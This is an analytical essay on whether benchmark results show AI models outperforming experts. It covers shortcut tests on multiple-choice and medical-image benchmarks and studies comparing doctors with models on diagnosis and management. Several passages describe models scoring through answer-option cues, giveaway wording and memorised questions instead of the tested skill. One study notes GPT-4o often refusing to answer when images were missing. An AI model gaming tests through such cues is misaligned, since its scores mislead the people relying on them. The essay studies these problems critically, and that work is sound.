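Even with a correct answer key and careful grading, a model can answer a question correctly without the ability it is meant to test. For example, a hurried writer might add this question to the driving theory test: "A ball rolls into the road. Do you (a) speed up, (b) sound your horn, (c) slow down and be ready to stop, because a child may follow it, or (d) change lanes?" Someone who had never seen a car could pick (c), because it is the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. Question writers often spell out the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it, and spend less effort on the wrong ones.

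Typical case descriptions can also give answers away. Exam writers rarely include irrelevant details, so if a patient in an exam question keeps pigeons, the diagnosis is probably related to birds. A model trained on enough exam questions can make that connection and answer without using the rest of the case.

People gain less from such patterns because they have seen far fewer items. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system, unlike a person, can exploit accidental correlations between its training items and the test items. People pick up some tricks, which is why guides for exam writers warn against conspicuously long answers. But a doctor who helps set a human baseline may see only a few dozen items in the benchmark's style.

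Some researchers look for these patterns with a partial-input test, which removes information needed to answer an item and checks whether the model still scores above chance. Others change the item and check whether the score drops. Neither result is much use for comparing the model with experts unless experts take the altered test too, because they might do just as well without the missing information, or their scores might drop just as far. In most of the studies below, experts didn't take the altered test.

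### Showing only the options

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the right option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

One ARC item asks which of four objects would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, on the grounds that everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

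Models trained to guess from the options alone can do better still. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that one such model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the images or the questions. Each item has ten options, so chance is 10%. This shows that the options contain patterns a model could use, but not that an ordinary model relies on them when it also has the question.

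Balepur and colleagues compare the models' tactics to the informed guesses of students who partly know a subject. They tested only models, so it's unclear how well a science teacher would do with the same answer options and no questions.

### Removing the image

ReXVQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the questions from radiologists' reports. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *ReXVQA* that Google's MedGemma model scored 83.8% on about 200 of the questions, while the best of three radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) scored 77.3%. They called this a milestone at which AI exceeds expert performance on chest X-rays.

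Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) then trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA's 572,952 public training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-reading model they tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. No radiologist could prepare this way, because reading that many questions at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take more than four years of working days.

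The text-only model beat radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays, so outscoring them there can't be good evidence of reading X-rays better than they do. MedGemma may well have used the images, but its score doesn't establish that. Asadi and colleagues did not have radiologists answer without the X-rays, but that hardly matters here because the text-only model beat the score radiologists got with the X-rays.

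It matters more when the model's score falls partway. Suppose a benchmark has 400 X-ray questions with four options each, and a model scores 70% with the X-rays and 45% without them. Chance is 25%, and the standard error is about 2.5 points, so luck can't explain the extra 20 points. If the model either works out an answer from the words or guesses at random, the share *x* that it works out satisfies

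*x* + (1 − *x*)/4 = 0.45

which gives *x* ≈ 0.27. The model behaves as if the text alone were enough for about 27% of the questions.

Those 45 of the model's 70 points aren't necessarily fake, since it may have read the X-rays on those questions too when it had them. Also, 25% is not always the right baseline. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a rule that scored about 28% without reading the question, by picking whichever option was most often correct in the training data.

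Suppose that radiologists score 65% on this benchmark with the X-rays. If they also get 45% without them, the text contains clinical clues that both the radiologists and the model can use, and these clues don't change what the model's five-point lead means. If the radiologists get only 27% without the X-rays, the model gets much more from the wording than they do, which may account for its entire lead. Researchers can't tell these cases apart unless they also test the radiologists without the X-rays.

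*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. It scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. On a benchmark from another journal, *JAMA*, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6% to 82.9%, probably because the case descriptions often contain enough information to make the diagnosis. *JMed48k* (2026) also found a relatively small drop, from 77.3% to 68.1%, for commercial models on radiology questions from Japanese licensing exams.

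The most detailed breakdown comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, who removed different parts of the questions in six medical image benchmarks. These are averages for thirteen configurations of open models:

| What the models saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

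Removing the question text lowered these models' scores by 19 points, while removing the image lowered them by only 9. This is a problem for benchmarks that are supposed to measure how well models read images.

Some figures in this literature overstate how much the test questions reward statistical patterns. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their scores on six benchmarks when the images were missing, but this ratio includes lucky guesses. One of the six, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images could keep two thirds of its score by guessing at random.

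The prompt also affects how well a model scores without images. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without images, because it often refused to answer. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked for a guess than when they left the image out without comment. A low score without the image may therefore reflect a model's caution, and telling the model that the image is missing can lead a test to understate how well it can answer from the text alone.

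A more revealing check is to swap the image for one that calls for a different answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses this check and finds that models can be accurate without using the X-ray, and can still be inaccurate when they do use it. Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions so that a wrong option became the right one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they interpret this drop as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers.

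The same scores show that GPT-5 must have used the image on at least 35% of the questions. A model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so it could be right on only one of them, and its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%. Some of the drop may also come from harder replacement images, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors' scores on the swapped versions would help show how much.

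### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, because the answer is no longer listed, while a model that has learned to associate certain words in the question with certain answers would be more likely to pick a familiar-looking wrong option.

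All six models did worse. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points, and Llama-3.3-70B fell to 42.6%.

The study had no human participants, but doctors would probably lose points too. The original questions ask for the best of the listed options, so test-takers can compare them. In the altered version, they must be confident that every remaining option is wrong, which is harder when the second-best treatment is also reasonable. The clinician could not confirm the new answer for 32 of the 100 altered questions, which suggests that such doubts are common. Test-takers may also avoid "none of the other answers" because exam writers often use it as filler.

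If doctors lost 10 points on these 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's drop of 9 would be unremarkable, but Llama's drop of 38 would still be far larger than the doctors'. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the weaker models relied on familiar answers, but little evidence that the best one did.

### Rewording and reordering

Wang and colleagues tested whether models use an option's length and detail as a clue that it is correct. They had GPT-5.4 edit the options of 306 questions so that the correct one no longer stood out in these ways, without changing the medical content. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 model configurations. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the edits drew them towards particular options and didn't just confuse them. When the team toned down wrong options containing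 giveaway words such as "always" and "never" in another 101 questions, accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

The 6.6-point effect is modest, but about the size of MedGemma's lead over the best resident on ReXVQA. The benchmarks are different, so this doesn't show that the lead came from option length. Human reviewers judged nearly all of the sampled edits medically valid, but they did not take the edited test. Longer, more specific wrong answers might mislead doctors too.

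Changing the order of the options seems to matter less. When Gu and colleagues shuffled them, GPT-5's score on the 175 questions fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the images and rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them. These are differences of ten and eight questions, and some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. They reported no human scores for the shuffled versions, but shuffling would presumably have little effect on people.

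### Testing on newer questions

A model may also remember answers it saw in training. This problem, called contamination, is separate from patterns in the wording. It affects coding benchmarks too, since the solutions are often public. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised models' accuracy, which suggests the models had learned something about those particular tests.

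The natural check is to test models on questions written after their training data ended. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* comes close to this. It gave four models from 2025 the Japanese medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025, 793 questions in all, and they scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. The 2025 exam had little time to enter the training data, whereas the 2019 exam had been available for years.

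These scores combine both exams, but they still limit how badly the models could have done on the newer one. The weakest model, Grok-4, made about 35 mistakes. If all of them were on the 2025 exam, and each exam supplied about half the questions, Grok-4 would still have scored about 91% there. So memory of old questions can't explain most of its success. Human candidates sat the same exams, so unlike in the earlier checks, people also faced the newer questions. Microsoft's results on the newest SDBench cases support the same conclusion.

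But new questions only guard against remembered answers. If the same kind of people write next year's exam in the same style, it will again have overlong correct options and details, such as pigeons, that give away the answer.

### Script concordance tests

In a script concordance test, the test-taker decides how new information should change a judgement. Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung of a patient with chest pain, then learns that pressing on the ribs makes the pain worse. The test-taker rates the effect from −2 (the clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no effect.

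Experts answer the same questions, and the spread of their answers becomes the scoring key, so there is no single correct answer. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a test on pain relief with a panel of 13 geriatricians. Under the usual scoring method, if eight of them chose −1, four chose 0 and one chose −2, then −1 earns a full mark, 0 earns half a mark, −2 earns an eighth, and the positive ratings earn nothing.

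This format removes some of the usual shortcuts. The five options are the same for every question, so none stands out, and the new information may be irrelevant. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* that random answers would score two standard deviations below the average of real test-takers.

Liam McCoy of the University of Alberta and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten AI models. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians who had taken the same tests. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. The strongest models matched or outperformed students on several of the exams, but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

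The models chose extreme ratings too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, possibly because they learned from exam questions, where nearly every detail matters, while patients also mention many details that don't matter.

This is better evidence than most of the altered tests provide, because people answered the same questions. But the attending physicians had an advantage, since the answer key comes from experts like them. Scores also depend on which experts set the key. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against different panels of 20, and their median score fell from 69.1 with a panel of residents to 65.4 with experienced physicians.

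A model can also lose marks by using the scale differently from the experts. If it answers −2 where most experts say −1, it may get almost no marks even though it has the direction right. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* notes that experts themselves can misunderstand the five-point scale, and cites a recommendation to use three points instead. Rescoring the models' answers on three points would show how much of the gap comes from exaggeration rather than from updating in the wrong direction.

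The results are also from 2025, and current models might do much better. The ranking of models has already changed once. In the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the older GPT-4o scored 63.6% and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%. In the later version, another reasoning model, o3, came first.

### How filtering questions skews the comparison

A benchmark's makers can try to remove weak questions by deleting those that models answer too easily, but this biases the benchmark against those models. For example, a doctor and a model might each get 70% of 1,000 questions right, with unrelated mistakes. If the makers keep only the 300 questions that the model missed, the model scores 0% on the new benchmark and the doctor still scores about 70%. If they keep only the 300 that the doctor missed, the scores are reversed, although neither the doctor's ability nor the model's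 has changed.

The bias also affects comparisons between models. A new model with the same ability as the old one but different mistakes would score 70% on the questions the old one missed, and would seem far better. Humanity's Last Exam is biased in this way against the models that screened its questions, and GPQA Diamond is biased in favour of its original experts.

Asadi and colleagues filtered three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models could answer without the image, which left 23–26% of the questions. Luck alone would remove many good questions, so the share removed overstates the share that were faulty. With five options, three models guessing at random and independently would eliminate 49% of the questions, because the chance that all three guess wrong is 0.8³, or 51%.

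On the questions that remained from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The filter had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 answered incorrectly from the text alone, and adding the image often didn't change its answer. Models also score below chance on the filtered subset that Wang and colleagues built, getting 5.2% from the text alone when random guessing would get roughly 20%. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating scores on their filtered sets as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that took no part in the filtering. The same warning should apply to comparisons with people.

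Filtering doesn't always remove the shortcuts, either. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and GoldenSwag is a filtered version of it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* found that a model trained to guess the answer from the options alone scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. Declerck and colleagues worry that questions people write specifically to defeat a model can overemphasise rare situations and end up testing a few quirks of that model. Editing a flawed question, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems because it keeps the question in the test.

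### When patterns are part of expertise

One objection to these checks is that experts use patterns too. A good doctor who hears that a 70-year-old smoker is coughing up blood will think of lung cancer before looking at the scan. If a model does the same, its score without the scan reflects medical knowledge.

Balepur and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They read models' written reasoning on options-only questions and found that models more often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the hidden question than relied on superficial cues. On ARC, when a model guessed the hidden question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is not a perfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but reconstructing a question from four possible answers takes more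 than spotting superficial cues.

*BenchMarker* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models scored much higher on questions they could also answer from the answer options alone, but slightly lower on questions the tool had flagged as containing shortcuts. The first group may simply contain many easy questions.

A high partial-input score doesn't by itself show that a model is cheating or that a question is bad. That depends on whether the pattern behind the score also holds outside the test. The link between smoking and lung cancer, for example, holds for real patients as well as in exam questions. A tendency for the longest option to be correct helps only in an exam, because patients don't come with a list of possible answers.

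Base rates can also differ between exams and clinics. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they had not supplied. Across the five types of image, the model named diseases far more often than it called the image normal, and its common answers included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. The prompt did invite a diagnosis, but these are poor guesses about a typical patient's skin or heart. Expertise includes knowing how common diseases are among one's own patients, and a model that learned base rates from teaching cases may predict rare and serious diseases too often.

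Newer models may also do better on these checks. When Bedi and colleagues removed the correct answer, the reasoning models' scores fell least, and Gu and colleagues found that newer generations improved even under their stress tests. Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models in these studies, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how current models would score.

The strongest evidence that models can do more than repeat patterns comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The AI had no known proof to recall and no answer options to choose from, and the proof has a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for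 years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

This refutes the general claim that AI models only recall or recombine known answers. It doesn't explain why MedGemma, a different and much smaller model, scored 84% on chest X-ray questions. A model that can reason may still use a shortcut when one is available. Researchers who want to claim that a model reads X-rays better than radiologists need to rule out shortcuts in their own questions, and they could begin by giving the model and the radiologists the questions without the X-rays.

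## Medicine: comparisons of doctors and models

Researchers have compared doctors with AI models on licensing exams, written cases, consultations with actors and the records of real patients. Models have done better in most of these comparisons, including the more realistic ones. But the doctors and models nearly always worked from text and seldom did a doctor's whole task.

### From exam questions to written cases

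Licensing exams stopped distinguishing between good models once they were all scoring close to full marks. The four models tested on the Japanese exams scored within about 13 questions of one another, out of 793. High marks also do not show how well a model can apply its knowledge. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, warns that a model with top marks on multiple-choice questions may still do badly on script concordance tests, on which the best models scored lower than attending physicians.

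The cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* are harder, and researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. A 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, which the comment lists, used 302 of them. Twenty internists had the right diagnosis in their top ten in 44% of cases, and a version of Google's PaLM 2 model did in 59%.

Two randomised trials led by Ethan Goh mainly tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors, using written cases based on real patients. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnosis, compared with 74% for doctors. On management, or deciding what to do next for the patient, it scored 44%, compared with 36%. A much more famous study later used the doctors who had worked without GPT-4 as its human baseline.

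### The *Science* experiments

That study is the one by Brodeur and colleagues, whose emergency cases served as the statistical example earlier. It contains six experiments with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 models. The team recruited doctors for direct comparison only in the emergency experiment. Elsewhere it mostly relied on historical controls, which are scores that people earned on the same cases in earlier studies. These are the figures from the 2024 preprint:

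| Experiment | Human comparison | Human result | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published journal cases | None (compared with GPT-4) | – | Right diagnosis listed in 78% |
| Written reasoning, 20 cases in four stages | Historical | Attending physicians: 28 of 80 perfect scores | 78 of 80 |
| Management, 5 cases | Historical | 34% | 86% |
| Diagnosis, 6 cases | Historical | 74% | 97% |
| Estimating probabilities, 5 cases | Historical | Varied by case | Similar to GPT-4 |
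| Emergency patients at triage, 79 cases | Two internists | 54% and 48% | 66% |

The preprint describes a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Most of them took part only in the probability experiment, in which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4 in that experiment. It came closer to the correct range than both GPT-4 and the human participants on only one test, for heart disease. So the largest comparison group provides little of the evidence that the model is better than doctors.

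The widest gap was in management, and it is wider still in the final version in *Science*, at 89% to 34%. allenlimd, a physician who wrote to the journal about the study, argues that the scoring rewarded long lists. One question, about a patient losing weight, had 19 points available across 22 items, with no deductions for needless tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food. In one of the journal cases, where the patient had Crohn's disease, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

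This probably inflated the model's score, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also tends to write at length, yet it scored only 42% on the same management cases. If long answers were enough, GPT-4 should also have scored well above the doctors. The comparison with historical controls is uncertain too, because different people had graded the doctors' answers, and some graders are more generous than others. Five cases is also a small sample, regardless of how many doctors answer them.

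The written-reasoning experiment used a ten-point scale for how well someone documents their thinking, so a doctor who reasons well but writes two terse lines will lose points. On the same cases, the team also measured the share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each side listed at the start, which may matter more to a patient than how well the reasoning is written up. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the doctors' or GPT-4's.

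Memorizing published cases seems to have contributed little, if anything, to the model's score. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the journal cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference could easily be chance, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect of memorization.

The preprint's title began "Superhuman performance", and its discussion claimed superhuman results in every experiment. But by its own figures, the model's leads on the six diagnostic cases and on dangerous diagnoses were not statistically significant. The *Science* version dropped "superhuman" from the title and, according to allenlimd, acknowledges that the gains on those two measures were not robust.

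### Second opinions on emergency patients

For the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly picked 80 patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks, and could retrieve records for 79. They took the text of each record at three points. At triage, it held little more than a nurse's note and vital signs. By the second point, it also held the emergency doctor's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports, and by the third, the admitting team's notes.

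Two physicians on the research team read each full record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists of possible diagnoses. To hide who had written each list, the team reduced it to a ranking of at most five diseases and had a language model spell out abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism".

The blinding mostly worked, since each grader answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists. One grader identified the source correctly 14.8% of the time and the other 2.7%, according to the preprint. If these are shares of all the lists, the first grader guessed on 16.5% and was right about nine times in ten, so a few lists probably still contained clues. The grading of those few would have to be strongly biased to produce the model's lead.

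The model's lead over the better internist shrank from 11 points at triage to 9 after the emergency doctor's evaluation and 4 at admission. There are at least three possible reasons. allenlimd thinks the model's advantage lies in situations with little information. Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that the human participants were internists, so only the admission stage fell within their specialty. The later records also contained the treating doctors' own assessments, which would help any reader and may have narrowed the gap. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

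Panthagani's more basic objection is that an emergency doctor isn't trying to guess the final diagnosis. When a patient has chest pain, the doctor lists a heart attack before heartburn because a heart attack could kill the patient. If the list has only five places, the doctor would lose marks for being properly cautious. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition.

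Two other studies compared models with emergency doctors. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* used the records of 154 emergency patients at a hospital in China. Fifteen junior emergency doctors got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% and ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 both scored 86%. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* concludes that there is no clear evidence of an AI advantage, although the doctors scored 92% and three OpenAI models scored between 97% and 99%. The Boston result is therefore probably not due entirely to the choice of internists, but neither study shows how a model compares with senior emergency doctors on hard cases.

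Several specialists who commented for the Science Media Centre praised the study but objected to how others described it. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the press release too optimistic for saying that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model had given a second opinion on paper, and nobody had to act on it. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary but noted that the model saw no scans, heart traces or patients. Wei Xing wanted to know whether the model's mistakes were concentrated in groups such as elderly patients or people who don't speak English.

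Deciding how to treat a patient can be a different skill from diagnosis. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* tested an older model, GPT-4-turbo, on 1,000 emergency visits. The model predicted whether the hospital had admitted the patient with 43% to 58% accuracy, depending on the prompt, while a resident physician scored 83%. The resident was also better at predicting scans (79% against 74%) but worse at predicting antibiotics (78% against 83%). The answer key was what the hospital had done, which may have favoured a doctor used to American practice. Current models may do far better, but a good diagnostic score wouldn't show that they do.

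Brodeur and colleagues call the second-opinion task a proof of concept. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, doubts that the model would have done as well on the records of a patient after a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Rodman told Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), that models are good at using information a physician has already gathered, but not at examining patients, phoning colleagues and investigating. In the emergency experiment, hospital staff had done all of that before the model started.

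The model, o1, is also old by now. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*, Thomas Buckley, one of the study's lead authors, compares its late-2024 release to "ancient history".

### Consultations with actors

Google has tested whether a model can gather the information itself. Its researchers borrowed a format from medical schools in which a student interviews an actor playing a patient and examiners grade the conversation.

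The first of these studies, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), compared 20 primary care doctors with a system called AMIE. Actors in Canada and India played 159 patients. For each patient, the actor had one typed conversation with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialist physicians then read the conversations and graded the diagnoses. According to the *Nature Medicine* comment, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the doctors' in 66%. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

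Doctors rarely hold a whole consultation by live text chat. Those in this study had only two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated conversations in the same format. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that training the doctors might have improved their performance.

One check in the AMIE study suggests that the chat format harmed the doctors' diagnoses less than one might expect. When AMIE was given transcripts of the doctors' conversations, it diagnosed about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors. So the doctors had asked good enough questions, even in an awkward medium, but drew worse conclusions from the answers. A model graded the diagnoses in this check, but its grades elsewhere in the study were close to the specialists'.

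The ratings for empathy are easier to doubt. AMIE's replies were longer and better organised, which may have made it seem to be taking more time over the patient. The doctors couldn't use their voices or faces, as they normally do to put people at ease. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses got worse when the patient had poor English, the sort of weakness Xing asked about.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab et al., 2025; final version 2026) extended AMIE to images. Actors could share skin photographs, heart traces and medical documents during the chat. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the doctors' top three. This partly answers the complaint that such tests use only text, but doctors still could not press on a sore abdomen or watch someone walk.

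The third study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), moved from diagnosis to treatment. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 patients, each of whom returned for two more visits with new symptoms or test results. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate after 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

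AMIE and the doctors differed most in how precise their treatment plans were. AMIE's plans were precise enough in 96% of first visits, compared with 62% for the doctors. But the doctors typed their plans as free text, whereas in a clinic the ordering software suggests doses and a pharmacist checks the prescription. A doctor who types "start an antibiotic" in a study might choose a particular drug, dose and duration from a menu at work, so some of the gap may reflect the missing software. The scenarios also followed British guidelines, while the doctors practised in Canada and India. The doctors could consult the guidelines, but AMIE was built to search and cite them.

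Other conditions helped the doctors. Only a day or two passed between visits that were supposed to be weeks or months apart, so they had less to forget. Liévin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test about medicines, choosing questions that a Gemini model couldn't answer without the drug's label. AMIE runs on a Gemini model, so this choice put it at a disadvantage when it had no references. It still beat the doctors on the harder questions, by 51% to 42%. With references, the scores rose only to 58% and 48%.

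On the medicines test, the newer general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as AMIE, the specialised system. AMIE's scaffold improved how the older Gemini 1.5 Flash took a patient's history, but added little or nothing to Gemini 2.5 Flash in automated simulations.

### Working inside a hospital record

A 2026 study in *Nature* by Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA, an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview. MIRA worked inside a simulated hospital record system, where it could question the patient and request procedures. The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel, the hospital where Brodeur's emergency patients also came from.

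Ten physicians worked on 311 of the cases. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was nearly 88%, compared with 78% for the physicians. The *Nature Medicine* comment adds that MIRA requested 54% of the relevant procedures, while the physicians requested 38%.

The agent's lead is large enough, over enough cases, that it probably isn't due to luck in the choice of patients. But the task was narrower than real emergency medicine, because every patient had one of eight diagnoses. The physicians came from internal medicine, radiology, and the treatment of blood diseases and cancer, so again none were emergency specialists. The simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know what was wrong. These summaries tend to keep the details that matter and leave out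 the rest, so the simulated patients gave clearer answers than most real patients would.

### Limitations that recur

The comment in *Nature Medicine* compares eight of these studies. The table below gives one main result from each study and a limitation that the comment notes.

| Study | What earned the score | Doctors | AI | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | Six edited cases |
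| Goh, 2025 | Management reasoning | 36% | 44% | Five edited cases |
| McDuff | Right diagnosis in top ten | 44% | 59% | Edited cases with enough clues |
| Tu | Right diagnosis in top three | 76% | 90% | Actors, unfamiliar text chat |
| Saab | Right diagnosis in top three | 68% | 80% | Text chat, no physical examination |
| Liévin | Appropriate plan, first visit | 72% | 95% | Unfamiliar text chat, no chart review |
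| Brodeur | Right or close diagnosis at triage | 55% | 67% | Text only |
| Ferber | Right diagnosis | 78% | 88% | Old records, generated dialogue |

The AI led in all eight, by between 8 and 23 points. No single flaw can explain this pattern. For example, the text chat can't have affected the results from emergency records, nor the edited cases those from conversations with actors. The studies are therefore more convincing together than any one is alone. Newer models also outscored doctors on Microsoft's SDBench.

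The studies all share a flaw that could still make their results misleading. No model examined a patient or took responsibility for what happened next. Either someone had already described the patient in writing, or an actor was playing the patient from a script. The studies therefore support a claim about reasoning from information that is already in words or a few images. They provide little evidence about patients whose main symptom is something a doctor would notice on first seeing them.

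The table also covers fewer independent groups of doctors than it appears to. Two of Brodeur's experiments use the doctors from Goh's trials as historical controls, so counting both sets of results counts some of the same people twice. Most participants were generalists. However, every model in the table is now out of date, so current systems would probably score higher than the AI column shows.

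### Results that count against models

In April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes that each revealed a case in stages. Every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far.

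That seems at odds with Brodeur's emergency results, in which the model's lead over the doctors was widest at triage, when information was scarcest. Differences in scoring may explain part of the discrepancy. Brodeur's graders gave full credit to any list that contained the eventual diagnosis, whatever else was on it. Rao's graders, who were medical students, compared the models' answers with a standard medical manual. If a patient with chest pain turns out to have a blood clot in the lung, Brodeur's graders would give full credit to a list of "clot, pneumonia, heart attack", but Rao's could fail it if the manual also includes a torn aorta.

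Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* lists disabled web search and reasoning among the study's limitations. It also says that the most recent models did better than older ones, and HealthDay (2026) reports that models designed for reasoning beat the others. A current model with reasoning enabled would therefore probably fail less often, although these results can't show how much less.

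Even the results for final diagnoses are hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare reports that all the models were right more than 90% of the time, while HealthDay gives failure rates of "less than 0.40". The two outlets may be reporting different measures, such as partial and full credit.

The larger problem is that neither report gives a score for doctors on the 29 cases. The researchers say that clinicians keep several possibilities open while models settle too early on one answer, but supporting that comparison requires testing doctors on the same cases. If doctors also failed to match the manual 80% of the time, the result would not show that models do worse than doctors.

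NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests for dangerous advice rather than wrong diagnoses. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and leaving out a necessary action could count as harmful. According to the *Nature Medicine* comment, recommendations across 31 models could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

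"Up to" means this is the rate for the worst performer, and the figure doesn't show by itself that models are more dangerous than doctors, who also give harmful advice. The more useful finding is that a model's safety was only moderately correlated with its scores on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge, so a hospital that picks the model with the best exam results may not be picking the safest one. None of the diagnostic accuracy scores in the table above would identify the safest model either, because they count a harmless wrong guess the same as a fatal one.

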